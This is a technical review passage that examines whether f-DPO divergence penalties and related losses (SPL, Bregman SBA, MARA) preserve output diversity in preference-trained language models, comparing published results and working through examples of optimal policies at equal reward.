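A modest increase in temperature would probably give the reverse KL model the same word-level variety as the forward KL model. Linear interpolation between the reverse KL model's scores at temperatures 1.0 and 1.4 suggests it would match forward KL at about 1.05 on distinct-2 and 1.22 on self-BLEU. The distinct-2 estimate is probably a little low, because distinct-2 seems to rise faster at higher temperatures.

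The proportional gain from forward KL also depends on temperature. Its distinct-2 is 51% higher than that of reverse KL at 0.6, 39% higher at 1.0 and 8% higher at 1.4. A developer who samples at low temperatures would therefore see the largest relative difference between the two penalties, though both models repeat themselves a lot at those temperatures.

These results don't show that raising the temperature is the better choice, because the accuracy measure doesn't depend on sampled text. The reverse KL model would still score 67.19% at a higher temperature even if its responses were nonsense. There is some reason to suspect that its responses do get worse at a temperature of 1.4, where distinct-1 is more than four times its value at 1.0. Unless the responses became much shorter, the model used several times as many different words to answer the same prompts, and some of them were probably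 out of place. A fair comparison would need quality ratings for both models at several temperatures, which Wang and colleagues don't provide.

### What GPT-4 preferred

Wang and colleagues got one set of quality ratings, from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 compares answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, using at most 1,024 tokens (word pieces) per answer.

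The dissertation gives the results as percentages. The counts below are whole numbers inferred from those percentages, and they total 158, 159 or 160 judgements per comparison.

| Comparison | First model wins | Ties | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL against Jensen–Shannon | 12 (7.5%) | 124 (77.5%) | 24 (15.0%) |
| Jensen–Shannon against α = 0.5 | 30 (19.0%) | 117 (74.1%) | 11 (7.0%) |
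| α = 0.5 against forward KL | 14 (8.8%) | 138 (86.8%) | 7 (4.4%) |

GPT-4 preferred Jensen–Shannon to reverse KL in 24 comparisons and reverse KL in 12, even though Jensen–Shannon's accuracy was slightly lower. These results barely conflict, because the accuracies were practically equal. The evidence for the preference is also fairly weak. If GPT-4 chose at random whenever it didn't declare a tie, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6.5% of the time. That figure treats all the judgements as independent, but a question and its follow-up belong to the same conversation, so the real uncertainty is larger.

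The win for Jensen–Shannon over α = 0.5 is more convincing, since a split like 30 to 11 would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries. It agrees with the accuracy column, where Jensen–Shannon leads by 5 points. The win for α = 0.5 over forward KL points the same way, but a split like 14 to 7 would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of reverse KL with either α = 0.5 or forward KL, the penalties that clearly increased diversity, so the MT-Bench results don't show how much quality a developer would lose by switching to one of them.

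GPT-4 rated about three-quarters or more of the pairs in each comparison as ties. This may partly be because none of these small models answered the questions well. In one published example, the Jensen–Shannon model's explanation of the central dogma of molecular biology contains the same sentence about ribosomes three times. GPT-4 described the answer as "repetitive and not well-structured" but preferred it to the answer from a model trained by reinforcement learning because it was more accurate.

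The example also shows that the MT-Bench result has little to do with diversity. GPT-4 judged one answer at a time from each model, so it could not tell whether a second answer to the same question would have differed.

In the dissertation, Wang recommends that practitioners try Jensen–Shannon first because it generally gives more varied responses than reverse KL and GPT-4 evaluations favoured it. This advice is stronger than the evidence supports, because the diversity gain disappears on some scores and the GPT-4 result is based on 36 judgements that weren't ties. Wang also suggests training several models with different divergences and letting users choose among them. The next chapter aims to increase diversity by training on comparisons between groups of responses instead of single responses, which Wang writes offers more control than f-DPO.

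## Do other teams find the same diversity gains?

Other teams have reproduced the diversity gains only in part. Kim and colleagues ran the fullest repetition, retraining several f-DPO variants as baselines for their new loss. Forward KL again gave more varied text and did much worse on preferences. Jensen–Shannon was slightly less varied than DPO on one measure and slightly more varied on another. Few other teams seem to have run f-DPO on text, and some cite the table from Wang and colleagues instead of repeating the experiment.

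### One SFT model and one set of hyperparameters

Kim and colleagues used the same model and dataset as the original experiment, Pythia 2.8B and the Anthropic HH dialogues. They trained one SFT model on about 161,000 preferred responses and started every later run from it. Each run made one pass through the preference data with β = 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the runs differed mainly in their loss function.

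They then tested each model on 100 prompts at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4 compared the model's response with the preferred response in the dataset, and separately with the SFT model's response. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, so each win rate comes from 200 judgements. These are the results for f-DPO:

| Model | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against SFT (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-1 |
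|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.5 | – | 3.508 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.723 | 0.139 | 0.299 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5 | 64.0 | 3.125 | 0.123 | 0.332 |
| Forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.354 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| Chi-squared | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.369 | 0.134 | 0.279 |

Unlike the original table, this one includes the SFT model and reports win rates based on text the models generated. The accuracy column in the original only measured how well the models ranked existing responses.

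The win rates are still imprecise. If the 200 judgements were independent, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. But each pair of responses was judged twice, so the margin could be as much as 10 points.

### Forward KL stays close to the SFT model

DPO training lowered entropy by 0.707, while forward KL training lowered it by only 0.154. But DPO raised the win rate against the preferred responses by 15 points, and forward KL raised it by one point. Against the SFT model, the forward KL model won 55.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with this many judgements.

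The original table didn't show whether forward KL training had changed the model much. In this experiment, GPT-4 detected little difference after the training, and the SFT model already had most of the "extra" variety. This fits the explanation that the forward KL loss becomes tiny after a small change in the probabilities, although win rates alone can't confirm it.

The result for α = 0.1 is more promising. This penalty is close to reverse KL, and Wang and colleagues had tried nothing between reverse KL and α = 0.3. Its win rate against the preferred responses is only one point below DPO's, a difference of two judgements out of 200. Its entropy is 12% higher than DPO's, so it avoided nearly half of DPO's entropy loss, and its self-BLEU is also better.

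Against the SFT model, however, the α = 0.1 model won 64.0% of comparisons and DPO won 71.5%, so the two win rates give different estimates of how much quality the α = 0.1 model lost. Kim and colleagues also tried α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and chose 0.1 because it had the best win rate. They didn't search over β for DPO in the same way, so DPO with a slightly larger β might have done equally well.

### Jensen–Shannon does not recur

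Jensen–Shannon had slightly higher entropy than reverse KL in the original experiment (12.31 against 12.25) but slightly lower entropy here (2.723 against 2.801). The two papers report entropy on different scales, so only the direction of the difference can be compared.

The simplest explanation is that Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL behave almost identically at β = 0.1, and small random differences in training determine which scores higher. If there is a real effect, a decrease in entropy is more plausible than an increase, because Jensen–Shannon's optimal policy favours high-reward responses more strongly than reverse KL's does at the same β.

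The win rates are no clearer. Jensen–Shannon's win rate is 3.5 points higher than DPO's against the preferred responses and 1.5 points lower against the SFT model, but both gaps are well within the margin of error.

### When the diversity scores disagree

Chi-squared has by far the lowest entropy in the table, 15% below DPO's. But its self-BLEU is better than DPO's, so its responses to the same prompt shared fewer phrases. Jensen–Shannon also has lower entropy but better self-BLEU than DPO, though the differences are smaller.

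Which penalties give more variety than DPO depends on the metric. All four alternatives beat DPO on Self-BLEU, but only α = 0.1 and forward KL beat it on entropy. On Distinct-1, only forward KL does, and by only 0.002.

Distinct-1 isn't relevant to this question, because here it is computed from a single response per prompt. The low scores for Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared mean only that those models repeated words more within a response, wrote longer responses, or both. For the same reason, the lack of a gain for forward KL doesn't contradict the 38% gain that Wang and colleagues found.

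The conflict between entropy and self-BLEU is harder to dismiss, since both use five responses per prompt. With only 100 prompts, some of it may be noise. The forward KL model has a better self-BLEU than the SFT model it started from, despite its lower entropy, so a difference of 0.008 in self-BLEU probably doesn't mean much. DPO trails Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared by similar amounts, 0.006 and 0.011. The gains for forward KL and α = 0.1 are larger and appear in both scores.

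### Changing how the policy is fitted

Kim and colleagues also tested the pairwise version of f-PO and their own Bregman preference optimization. Both kinds of loss keep DPO's reverse KL penalty but change how training fits the policy.

| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against SFT (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
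| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.436 | 0.166 | 0.271 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.531 | 0.154 | 0.283 |
| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.298 | 0.168 | 0.290 |
| f-PO, reverse KL | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.321 | 0.182 | 0.268 |
| Bregman, BA | 51.0 | 75.5 | 2.803 | 0.141 | 0.320 |
| Bregman, KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.901 | 0.151 | 0.332 |
| Bregman, LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.908 | 0.139 | 0.321 |
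| Bregman, SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.010 | 0.132 | 0.340 |

(Jeffrey's divergence is the sum of the two KLs. BA, KLIEP, LSIF and SBA are different choices of the function inside the Bregman loss.)

All four f-PO models are less varied than DPO on all three scores. Kim and colleagues explain that DPO already fits the policy to its target with forward KL, the mass-covering direction, and that the alternatives cover less. Jensen–Shannon lowers entropy by 3% when used as a penalty and by 10% when used to fit the policy.

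The original f-PO paper neither confirms nor contradicts these diversity gains, because Han and colleagues report win rates and benchmark scores but no measure of diversity. They describe α as a control that moves the model between mode-seeking and mode-covering behaviour, but their evidence is a smooth change in win rate. They could have measured diversity directly, since they sampled four responses to each of 512 prompts.

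The win rates changed a lot between the two papers. With preference data alone, Han and colleagues report that f-PO with α = 0.1 beat the SFT model 80.5% of the time, against 58.0% for DPO, a lead of 22.5 points. In the later experiment the lead is 4 points, mostly because DPO did much better. The set-ups differ, since Han and colleagues used only the helpfulness half of the dataset and a temperature of 0.8, and copied their DPO figures from Ji and colleagues. Still, f-PO's advantage seems to have depended heavily on a weak DPO baseline.

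For the larger models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, Han and colleagues chose quite different values of α, using 0.99 in three of four settings and 0.925 in the fourth. At α = 1, f-PO has the same outer function as DPO, so these versions were close to the standard loss, and their success gives little evidence about moving to a distant divergence.

### The Bregman loss

SBA (scaled Basu's power divergence) has the best results in the table. It beats DPO on both win rates and all three diversity scores, and Kim and colleagues note that no other loss they tested does so.

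They start by rewriting the DPO loss. Let R = (u₋/u₊)^β, which is 1 at the start of training and falls as the model learns to favour the preferred response. The model's predicted probability that a labeller would choose that response is 1/(1 + R), and the DPO loss is log(1 + R).

In a perfectly trained model, R would equal the probability that people choose the rejected response divided by the probability that they choose the preferred one. A Bregman divergence measures how far R is from this true ratio. To calculate it, take a convex function h, draw its tangent at R, and find the gap between h and the tangent at the true ratio. Nobody knows the true ratio for a given pair, but Kim and colleagues prove that training can minimise the average gap using only the recorded choices. One choice of h gives DPO. Another gives the SBA loss, apart from a constant:

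R^(λ+1) / (4(λ+1)) − R^(−λ) / (4λ)

With a flexible enough model and perfect training, every valid h leads to the same optimal policy as DPO. In practice, h changes how heavily training weights each pair. When the predicted probability for a pair has risen from 50% to 91%, DPO pushes the two responses apart about a fifth as hard as it did at 50%, while SBA with λ = 1.2 pushes about eight times as hard as it did at 50%. SBA therefore concentrates on pairs where the model is already confident, and Kim and colleagues had to stop R from going below 0.01 in the loss to keep training stable.

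So SBA's higher entropy doesn't come from a mass-covering penalty. In the same experiment, f-DPO with α = 0.1 has higher entropy and lower self-BLEU than SBA, but SBA stands out because it improves both diversity and win rate.

Kim and colleagues compared their own method, SBA, with DPO in a way that gave SBA an advantage. They tried eight values of λ for SBA and one setting for DPO, and the 57.0% in the table is SBA's best result. SBA's eight win rates against the preferred responses range from 46.0% to 57.0% and average about 52%, and three are below DPO's 48.5%. Even without this selection, two equally good models would differ by 8.5 points or more about 9% of the time, assuming the judgements are independent.

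They also combined SBA with f-DPO, replacing log u with f′(u) inside R. For Jensen–Shannon, entropy was 2.721, 2.626, 2.856 and 2.986 at λ = −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The dip at λ = 0 has no obvious cause. If it is noise, then noise of about 0.1 is normal here, and the gap of 0.08 between Jensen–Shannon and DPO is not evidence of a real difference.

Forward KL did poorly with every version of the loss. Its win rate ranged from 31.5% to 39.5% against the preferred responses and from 49.5% to 60.0% against the SFT model. These results don't clearly test whether forward KL training stops too early. If it does, SBA's extra emphasis on confident pairs could help, but the limit on R probably removes any pair with a predicted probability above 99%, and forward KL can reach that level quickly.

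### Summarization with GPT-J

Kim and colleagues ran a second test on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, raised β to 0.5 and took one loss from each family, the one with the highest win rate in the dialogue experiment. For f-DPO this was chi-squared, so the test contains no result for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon or the alpha-divergences as penalties. At a temperature of 0.25 they found:

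| Loss | Win rate against preferred summaries (%) | Win rate against SFT (%) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 63.0 | 0.597 | 0.276 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 46.0 | 60.5 | 0.596 | 0.258 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.5 | 70.5 | 0.571 | 0.302 |
| Bregman, SBA | 61.0 | 71.0 | 0.565 | 0.318 |

Chi-squared again has lower entropy than DPO, but it no longer has a higher win rate. With Jensen–Shannon, f-PO is more varied than DPO here, although it was less varied in dialogue. The explanation that f-PO covers less than DPO therefore doesn't hold across tasks, at least at this low temperature.

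SBA's lead over DPO grows to 14 points when both are compared against the preferred summaries, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, λ was changed to −0.5, a value that gave a win rate of 48.0% in dialogue, no better than DPO. A developer using SBA on a new task would probably have to search for λ again.

### Few other repetitions

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also tests f-DPO with a forward KL penalty, using Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic HH and sampling 25 responses per prompt. The paper's own method, TDPO, keeps DPO's reverse KL penalty and adds a forward KL term, calculated at every token, which discourages the policy from drifting further from the reference model on rejected responses than on preferred ones. The second version of TDPO was more accurate than both DPO and forward KL f-DPO, and it also did well on entropy. This is some evidence that adding forward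 KL to reverse KL can help, though it again comes from a team comparing its own method with baselines.

Another team has tested the Bregman loss. *TokenRatio* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic HH and grouped the Bregman loss with DPO and TDPO, describing all three as having lower entropy and higher self-BLEU, a sign of "mild mode-seeking". The Bregman loss may still have produced somewhat more varied outputs than DPO, but it doesn't stand out on this larger model as it did on Pythia. *TokenRatio* also proposes its own new loss, which comes out best.

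Other papers use the original f-DPO results without checking them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models on the same dialogue dataset but leaves out further f-DPO variants because, it says, Wang and colleagues had already shown that reverse KL works best. Reverse KL did have the best accuracy in their results, but its advantage in response quality is less clear, since Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared both had slightly higher win rates than DPO against the preferred responses in the later experiment. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites the trade-off between accuracy and diversity as background for its approach, which changes how developers select preference pairs.

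Recent work on keeping models diverse has used baselines other than f-DPO. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and compared their method with ordinary reverse KL training and with the method of Slocum and colleagues. Slocum's method gave more varied outputs than reverse KL in most cases, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its outputs were the least varied of everything they tested. A diversity gain on one model can evidently disappear on another, and nobody has tested f-DPO for this across several model families.

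Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, studied agents that navigate simple worlds or shop online. They counted how many different successful strategies each agent found, so changes in wording alone did not count as diversity. Their baselines were DPO, two adaptations of the pair-selection method from *Diverse Preference Optimization*, and two versions of DPO that allow ties, none of which used a divergence penalty other than reverse KL.

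Practical advice has hardly changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Jensen–Shannon as a balanced compromise between forward and reverse KL and "often best for general alignment". It suggests forward KL when diversity is critical, as in creative writing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, Jensen–Shannon had lower entropy than either KL. Forward KL did preserve variety, but the SFT model had slightly higher entropy and nearly the same win rate against the preferred responses without any preference training.

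## Do the gains survive comparison at equal reward?

The published experiments don't show that the diversity gains survive comparison at equal reward. Wang et al. and Kim et al. compared the penalties at the same β, and models trained with the penalties that clearly preserved more diversity also tended to learn less about what people prefer. A fairer test would compare models that earn the same reward, which requires choosing β separately for each penalty. In a simple case, reverse KL gives the most diverse outputs of any penalty at equal reward. Real language models are more complicated, and the experiments closest to a fair test don't report the most important comparison.

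### The same β asks for different changes

Suppose β is 0.1, the target reward margin between two responses is 1, and the preferred response stays as likely as it was under the reference model (u₊ = 1). The whole margin then has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

In f-DPO the margin is β(f′(u₊) − f′(u₋)), so f′(u₋) must be 10 below f′(1). Under reverse KL, this means log u₋ = −10. Under forward KL, −1/u₋ must fall from −1 to −11, so the rejected response only has to become 11 times less likely. The last column gives the entropies from the original dialogue experiment.

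| Penalty | log u₋ needed | Rejected response becomes rarer by | Published entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | −10.7 | 44,000 times | 12.31 |
| Reverse KL | −10.0 | 22,000 times | 12.25 |
| α = 0.3 | −4.6 | 102 times | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | −3.6 | 36 times | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | −3.0 | 20 times | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | −2.4 | 11 times | 13.01 |

The less a penalty requires the model to change, the higher the entropy, except that Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL are the wrong way round by 0.06. The big jump between those two and α = 0.3 also appears in both columns. In the repetition by Kim and colleagues the order fits without exception, with entropy rising from Jensen–Shannon through reverse KL and α = 0.1 (which needs a log ratio of −6.9) to forward KL. (Their fifth penalty, chi-squared, can't be placed in this order, because making the rejected response rarer adds at most 0.2 to the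 margin.)

The pattern fits the earlier suggestion that the extra variety comes from training that changes the model less. The forward KL model's win rate in the repetition also fits, since it was close to the SFT model's.

This is only a candidate explanation. The calculation considers a single pair and holds one response fixed, whereas real training changes both and may never reach the target margin. The penalties also fall into two loose groups, and many other explanations would fit that pattern.

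Comparing DPO at β = 0.42 with forward KL at β = 0.1 would test this explanation directly. Both need the same elevenfold drop, so if the explanation is right, the two models should have similar diversity and accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models with β at 0.3 and 0.9 for their calibration experiment, but they report no diversity scores for them.

### Reverse KL and maximum entropy

Suppose a prompt has n possible responses and the reference model gives each of them the same probability, 1/n. Since log π₀(y) is always −log n, reverse KL is then just log n minus the policy's entropy, and the training objective becomes

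expected reward + β × entropy − β log n

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity behind this step for any reference model.

The last term is a constant, so a policy with the same expected reward as the optimal one but higher entropy would score higher on the objective, which is impossible. Therefore no policy with that expected reward, whichever penalty produced it, can have more entropy than the optimal one. This holds for every expected reward between the plain average and the maximum, because lowering β from a very large value towards zero moves the optimal policy's expected reward from the first to the second.

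Here is an example with three responses that have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The formulas for the optimal policies give these results, with entropy in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

| Penalty | β | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.472 | 0.682 | 0.236 | 0.082 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Forward KL | 0.472 | 0.660 | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.766 | 0.866 |
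| Jensen–Shannon | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.913 | 0.485 |
| Forward KL | 0.378 | 0.707 | 0.186 | 0.107 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.896 | 0.695 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.800 | 0.804 |

When β is adjusted so that every policy earns a reward of 0.80, the penalties produce almost equally varied outputs, with reverse KL first, Jensen–Shannon second and forward KL third. At equal β, forward KL appears to produce the most varied outputs and Jensen–Shannon by far the least, but the policies also earn different rewards.

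Forward KL's apparent gain came entirely from accepting a lower reward. Raising β to about 0.553 under reverse KL gives a reward of 0.766 and an entropy of 0.873, slightly higher than forward KL's entropy at that reward.

The two policies still differ in shape when both have a reward of 0.80. Forward KL gives the worst response a probability of 0.107, compared with 0.082 under reverse KL. To reach the same reward, it also gives more probability to the best response and less to the middle one. So a policy can have a fatter tail and lower entropy at the same time.

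### When the reference model has favourites

A real reference model is far from uniform. At a fixed reward, the reverse KL optimum maximises entropy plus the average of log π₀(y), so it gives up some variety to put more probability on responses that are already likely under the reference model.

An identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that, among policies with the same expected reward, the reverse KL optimum is closest to the reference model as measured by reverse KL. By the same reasoning, the forward KL optimum is closest as measured by forward KL. Neither result establishes which optimum has higher entropy.

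Suppose the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with the same rewards as before. With β chosen so that the expected reward is 0.80, the results are:

| Penalty | β | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.199 | 0.604 | 0.392 | 0.004 | 0.694 |
| Forward KL | 0.238 | 0.623 | 0.354 | 0.023 | 0.749 |

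This time, forward KL produces more varied responses than reverse KL at equal reward. The entire gain comes from the lowest-reward response, which is nearly six times as likely as under reverse KL. Whether this variety is desirable depends on whether the reward scores that response accurately.

At the same reward of 0.807, neither penalty reaches the highest possible entropy. A policy reaches it when training rewards entropy directly and ignores the reference model. This would fail for a language model, because most possible strings of words are gibberish and the reference model keeps the policy away from them.

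All of this assumes that training finds the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also considers a model that can't represent that policy exactly. When β is small, even a slight advantage in reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference model, so training tends towards collapsed policies that score well. This is a qualitative prediction. If it holds, a real model trained with reverse KL could be much less varied than the formula implies, and the maximum-entropy argument would give little reassurance about its diversity.

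### The film review curve

Wang and colleagues plotted reward against entropy in a smaller experiment than the dialogue one. They trained GPT-2-large to write film reviews in the style of the IMDB dataset and used the sentiment classifier SiEBERT to compute the reward. This setup suits the question because the classifier can score any review the model writes.

In the reported results, entropy was lowest with reverse KL, followed by Jensen–Shannon, the alpha-divergences, and forward KL, which had the highest. This is also how the penalties are usually ranked, from least to most, for preserving diversity.

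But they don't say which penalty had the most entropy at a given reward. They also used a single β of 0.1 for every f-DPO model, so the order could again reflect how much each penalty lets the model change. With only one β, the points along each curve presumably come from different stages of training. A model that learns more slowly under its penalty would then spend longer at low reward and high entropy.

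To settle this question, someone could train GPT-2-large with each penalty at several values of β and compare entropies where the rewards match. The model is small enough that this would take little compute.

### Controlling entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues agree that the reverse KL penalty reduces diversity, but they propose a different remedy. Reverse KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, where cross-entropy is the average of −log π₀(y) over the policy's responses. One part keeps the policy near text that the reference model finds likely, and the other keeps it varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the two parts separate weights:

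expected reward + c × entropy − β × cross-entropy

(They call the entropy weight α, but c avoids confusion with the alpha-divergences.) When c equals β, this is the ordinary DPO objective. The pairwise loss also changes only slightly from DPO's:

−log σ(c log(π(y₊)/π(y₋)) − β log(π₀(y₊)/π₀(y₋)))

The optimal policy is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/c and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The ratio c/β therefore works like a temperature applied to whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call global temperature. It never changes which of two complete responses is more likely. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens the choice of each word separately, and one odd word can derail the rest of a sentence.

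The paper motivates SPL with an example in which 80% of people prefer response A to response B and the reference model gives both the same probability. With β = 0.1, the DPO optimum produces B about once in a million samples. With c = 1, SPL produces B 20% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. For comparison, a forward KL penalty with β = 0.1 would produce B about once in 29 samples.

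In this example, DPO with β = 1 would give the same result as SPL because the reference model assigns equal probability to every response. The methods differ when the reference model gives some responses higher probability than others. Raising β then pulls the policy back towards those responses, whereas raising c alone makes them less dominant too.

### Frontiers on Mistral-7B

To compare methods fairly, Slocum and colleagues plotted quality-diversity frontiers, curves showing the best diversity reached at each level of quality. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Anthropic HH preferences for 5,000 steps, with β = 0.1 throughout.

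They measured quality in three ways:

- win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 questions, mostly about programming, business and software
- average score from a separate reward model trained on the same preferences
- cross-entropy with the reference model, where lower is better

Slocum and colleagues plotted these against embedding distance, logical disagreement and content diversity, producing nine graphs. They ran SPL at global temperatures from 1 to 11 and DPO at ordinary temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also combined DPO with three sampling rules that exclude unlikely words, which allowed higher temperatures before the text broke down. The most permissive rule, min-p, was run at temperatures up to 4.

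SPL had a better frontier than DPO with plain temperature scaling on all nine graphs, and it beat every sampling method on six of them. On the other three, careful sampling from an ordinary DPO model was at least competitive. Such sampling is a demanding baseline for any new training method because it needs no retraining.

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues add f-DPO to the comparison, with α at 0, 0.001, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. This could have been the best available test of whether alternative divergences improve the frontier, but they don't discuss where the f-DPO models fall or give a table of scores. Their claim about six of the nine graphs concerns sampling methods, not f-DPO. They report only that they stopped the f-DPO sweep at α = 1 because responses became incoherent at higher values.

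All seven f-DPO models used the same β, so changing α changed both the strength and the shape of the penalty. None of the DPO models used a larger β. Even if f-DPO did better than DPO at a higher temperature, DPO with a stronger penalty might have matched it.

A second experiment by the same team allows a comparison at equal quality, but only for SPL. It tested another version of Mistral-7B, trained on the UltraFeedback preference data, on mathematics problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, DPO at a temperature of 1.1 and SPL at a global temperature of 1.1 both happened to solve 1.24% on a single try. With 128 tries, SPL solved 58.34% and DPO 54.07%.

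The gap is smaller on the hard problems from MATH, a more difficult dataset. DPO at a temperature of 1.1 and SPL at a global temperature of 1.2 both solved 0.85% of these problems on one try. In 128 tries, DPO at that temperature solved 30.62% and SPL solved 31.91%. Plain DPO solved about as many on one try (0.86%), but only 27.99% in 128 tries.

So two models can be equally good on one try but differ in how much useful variety their answers have. The advantage is fragile, though. The hard problems are only part of a sample of 200 from each dataset, so a gap of one point means little. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO nearly always did best.

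SPL also improved calibration on factual questions, but its diversity gains did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

### Collapse in both directions

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between forward and reverse KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. They note that β is often as low as 0.001 in reinforcement learning. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the reverse KL optimum makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The forward KL formula gives a factor of about 200.

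A user would hardly notice this very large numerical difference, because the forward KL policy still gives the better response 99.5% of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues also explain why a forward KL penalty need not produce the mass-covering behaviour expected from forward KL fitting. Training with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to fitting the policy to a fixed target by reverse KL. They prove that no corresponding equivalence holds for forward KL, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. On their project page, they warn that the forward KL optimum "may not be mass covering".

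In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random number that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured.

They fixed this by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good response z that the reference model finds likely, then gives every other good response y the reward

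r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The term MARA adds to the reward is larger for responses that have lower probability under the reference model. With a reverse KL penalty, it exactly cancels the effect of those probability differences, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the number experiment, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and gave more varied answers under either KL penalty.

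A test on creative questions gives a rare look at forward and reverse KL at almost the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot conversations, with MARA in both versions:

| Measure | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, same model as in training | 15.42 | 15.33 |
| Reward, different model and test set | 1.451 | 1.604 |
| Word-sequence diversity | 0.543 | 0.568 |
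| Embedding diversity | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Number of distinct kinds of answer | 4.14 | 4.62 |

Forward KL is ahead on all three diversity scores and on the second reward, which is the most favourable evidence for it in any of these comparisons. But none of the gaps exceeds about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain them. Both models also used MARA's altered rewards, so the result may not apply to an ordinary forward KL penalty.

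### Does a larger β restore variety?

In the three-response example, a developer could get more variety from reverse KL by raising β. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that this didn't work in practice. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty. At their standard β of 0.05, the trained model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT model's.

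When they raised β, performance dropped, as expected. But diversity among responses to the same input dropped too.

The formula for the optimal policy shows that raising β can make the policy less balanced between good responses over part of its range. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a case with two good responses, where the rarer one has the higher reward. The optimal policy prefers the rarer response when β is below about 0.13 and the more common one when β is above that. The two are equally likely only at that value, so raising β further shifts the policy toward the more common response.

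That explanation can't fully account for Kirk and colleagues' result, because their SFT model was more varied than the trained one, so a large enough β should eventually bring the variety back. Perhaps they didn't raise β far enough, or training stopped well short of the optimum. Either way, their result is a reason not to assume that a stronger reverse KL penalty can always replace a different divergence. But it comes from reinforcement learning on one task, and DPO may behave differently.

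### Rare responses

Supporters of forward KL can reply that entropy is the wrong measure to compare, because it is an average and a response with a probability of 0.1% barely affects it. Someone who samples a thousand answers to a hard problem may care a great deal whether the model still produces that response.

The theory partly supports this reply. In the optimal policy, the highest-reward response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, so the figures in the first table are also guaranteed minimums. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 below the best keeps at least 1/11 of its reference probability under forward KL, but may keep as little as 1/22,000 under reverse KL.

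Forward KL can keep some of this advantage at equal reward. In the example where the reference model favoured one response, the worst response had a probability of 0.023 under forward KL and 0.004 under reverse KL. The chance of it appearing at least once in 100 samples would be 90% under forward KL and 33% under reverse KL. An excellent answer that the reward model had underrated would therefore be much more likely to appear under forward KL, but if the reward model was right, users would see more bad answers.

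The advantage disappears when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, as in much training on mathematics. Under the optimal policy, correct answers then keep their relative odds from the reference model, as do wrong ones. Optimal policies can therefore differ only in the total probability of a correct answer, which is the expected reward. For a single prompt, every penalty in the first table thus has the same optimal policy at equal reward.

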